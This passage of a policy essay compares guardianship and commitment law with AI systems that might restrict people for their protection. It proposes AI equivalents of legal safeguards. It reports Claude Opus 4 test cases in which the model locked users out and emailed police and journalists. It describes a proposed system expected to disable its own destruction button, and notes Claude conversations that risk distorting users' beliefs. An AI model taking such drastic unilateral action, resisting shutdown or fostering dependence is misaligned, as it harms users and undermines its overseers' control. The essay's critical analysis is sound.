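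The exception is a system that users set up themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Paul could name his sister in advance, and she would have a week to accept. If the software later detected signs of a serious risk of suicide, it would tell Paul that it might alert her. It would also suggest ways for him to start the conversation himself. Trained reviewers would then look at the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they agreed that the risk might be serious, his sister would receive a short message, without a transcript, asking her to check on him.

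This feature is close to a crisis plan, but few people may know about it. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that a new user got no prompt to set it up, and that ChatGPT's voice mode at first denied that it existed. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers. People in support groups for suicidal thoughts told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside that they would like to choose such a contact while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, also a psychologist, said that people close to suicide often believe they are a burden, which could make them reluctant to name anyone.

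Leaving people alone can also harm them. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, parents or best friend. She killed herself. An alert might have saved her, but she might also have stopped confiding in a chatbot that sent alerts.

OpenAI's rule about danger to others has already changed under pressure. In June 2025 its software flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's account, and the company closed it. OpenAI later told Canada's AI minister that it had not contacted the police because it had seen no credible and imminent planning at the time. In February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. After ministers threatened legislation, OpenAI said it would refer such an account to the police under its new protocol, as The Logic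 reported. Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues against making chatbot companies report their users.

Models have also restricted people on their own initiative in tests. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, describes simulated cases in which users seemed to be doing something seriously wrong. When the model had control of a computer and instructions to take initiative, it often took drastic steps, such as locking users out of their systems or emailing the police and journalists. It was protecting other people rather than the users, but a model with the same access could also lock out a user it considers unwell.

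At present, AI systems influence people much more often than they restrict them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort people's beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, made up fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. In some conversations, users called the model "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm more highly than average. A company that relied on users' approval to judge whether its system was becoming too controlling could therefore be misled.

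### How far the analogy goes

The case for expecting trouble from protective AI can be set out as three premises:

1. People with protective power have tended to use it beyond the grounds that justified it.
2. They did so because of weak prediction, one-sided blame, conflicts of interest and rare review.
3. An AI system with similar power would be subject to the same causes.

Premise 1 fits Maine, where nearly all guardianships are full guardianships, and Minnesota, where commitments of sex offenders rarely end. But the overall use of protective power has fallen sharply at times, most obviously when American state hospitals emptied. Money, lawsuits and new laws were the main causes. Hospitals and guardians seldom gave up control without outside pressure, so the precedent is most worrying for an AI system that no outsider can pressure.

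For premise 2, researchers have thoroughly measured how weak prediction is. The evidence on blame, conflicts of interest and review comes more from known incentives and particular scandals, so it is harder to say how much each contributed.

Premise 3 needs a separate answer for each cause, starting with prediction. An AI system could probably judge Irene better than a doctor who meets her once, at night, because it could observe her for months. But when serious harm is rare, even an accurate system can wrongly flag far more people than it correctly flags. Suppose a system runs in ten million homes with one resident each, and one resident in 1,000 would come to serious harm this month. If it correctly classifies 99% of those who would come to harm and 99% of those who would not, it will correctly flag 9,900 people and wrongly flag 99,900. Hospitals would run out of beds long before admitting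 everyone flagged, but a system that controlled front doors could confine them all at once.

A single model would also make the same mistakes everywhere. Emanuel and colleagues could estimate the effects of holds because doctors in Allegheny County differ in how readily they hold people. If one model judged every patient, researchers would lose that comparison. Developers could restore it by having the software leave some borderline people free at random. Once they found an error, they could correct it in every home with one update, which no hospital system can do. But the company would have to accept responsibility for any deaths among the people its software left free.

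Blame affects developers even if it does not affect their software. Tumbler Ridge is an early example, since ministers summoned OpenAI's executives over a case the company had missed. The lower threshold for referrals may well be right, because a referral might have saved eight lives. But nobody will summon executives because the police questioned a harmless novelist. In self-harm cases, commercial pressure may discourage reporting, since customers can leave a chatbot that reports them, though someone who lives in a house controlled by an AI system cannot leave so easily.

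Software does not have some of the financial motives that a guardian might, such as hourly fees or the hope of inheriting Irene's house. The company that sells it may still charge a monthly fee, and a short-staffed care home may want residents to stay in their rooms. An empowerment objective can also create a conflict of interest when no money is involved. Heitzig and Potham expect their system usually to disable a button that would destroy it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. They expect it generally to leave a pause button working, unless it predicts that a pause would be too harmful to people. A guardian reasons in the same way when she opposes a petition to end the guardianship because she sincerely believes that her ward cannot manage without her.

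A system that records everything could review Irene's case every minute, but it would be checking its own earlier judgement against its own records, which is not a second opinion. April Parks filed paperwork while exploiting her wards, so keeping records does not by itself prevent abuse. Complete records would be very useful to an outside auditor, who could compare thousands of homes. Without an auditor, Irene would be in a weak position. The system would hold all the evidence about her, and because it runs her house, she could not show that she can run it herself. It might also control the telephone she would use to complain.

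Irene may not have a court to complain to. A guardian needs a judge's order, but if Irene's daughter installs the system and accepts the terms of service, no judge will see the case unless somebody sues. The law might treat the restrictions as voluntary, as it once treated the confinement of Willowbrook's residents and of HL at Bournewood.

An AI system could offer people constant support without confining them. Catherine Lake stayed in hospital because the judge could find nowhere else that would supervise her closely enough. Software could remind Irene to take her pills, turn off the gas, and guide her home by phone. In the table of invented scores, freedom with the hazards removed scores higher than confinement under both discount factors. If such support is cheap, many restrictions that courts now accept as necessary would no longer be needed. But the system would watch Irene all day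 and have the means to stop her, so a software update could turn the support into confinement.

### Equivalents of the legal safeguards

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should help people flourish, and warns that this aim can turn into paternalism. It distinguishes guidance that people have agreed to from goals that others define or enforce for them. Legal safeguards are meant to enforce a similar distinction. The table compares some of these safeguards with the closest AI proposals and products.

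| Legal safeguard | What an AI equivalent would require | Nearest proposal or product |
|---|---|---|
| Finding of incapacity | A test of this particular decision that does not count refusal as a symptom | Heitzig and Potham model how rationally people act, but use this to choose which options to offer |
| Standard of proof | A published probability threshold and well-calibrated estimates | OpenAI has a threshold in words for calling the police |
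| Notice | An explanation to the person before anything happens | Built: OpenAI warns users that it may alert their contact |
| Hearing | A decision by someone independent who can say no | Partly built: OpenAI's reviewers check every alert to a contact |
| Least restrictive alternative | A search for milder measures, and a penalty for closing off options | Proposed: penalties for side effects |
| Expiry date | A restriction that ends unless an outsider renews it | Proposed in part: binding commitments by the system |
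| Appeal | A body outside the company with power to reverse the decision | Partly built: users can appeal against bans, but OpenAI decides the appeals |
| Conflict-of-interest rules | Separation between whoever profits from a restriction and whoever approves it | Proposed in part: Laukkonen and colleagues favour many separate centres of oversight |
| Advance directive | Consent while the person is well | Built: Trusted Contact |

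The finding of incapacity may be the hardest part of these precedents to reproduce in an AI system. In Heitzig and Potham's framework, a low estimate of someone's rationality makes the system more cautious about what it offers them. This resembles the sliding scale for capacity and carries the same risk that worry about the outcome will lower the estimate. Making incapacity a separate condition for restriction would be safer, because the system could then never restrict a capable adult for her own good.

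Penalties for side effects exist mainly in research on simulated worlds. One, relative reachability, penalises a system for making situations unreachable that would have stayed reachable if it had done nothing. Locking Irene's door would incur the penalty, but developers set its size, and a large enough reward for keeping her alive would outweigh it.

Trusted Contact users can remove their contact at any time, which leaves them more freedom than most advance directives do. Paul could therefore remove his sister on the night he most needs her. Some people would want to bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did, with a version they could cancel only after a delay. This seems reasonable for an alert, which would mean some loss of privacy and an awkward conversation for Paul, but a system that could confine him would need much stronger safeguards.

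A developer could easily program Irene's door to unlock after 72 hours unless someone outside the company and the family renewed the restriction. That person would need time, some evidence from outside the system, and a willingness to refuse. English councils already provide this kind of outside check, and they approve nearly every application they fully assess.
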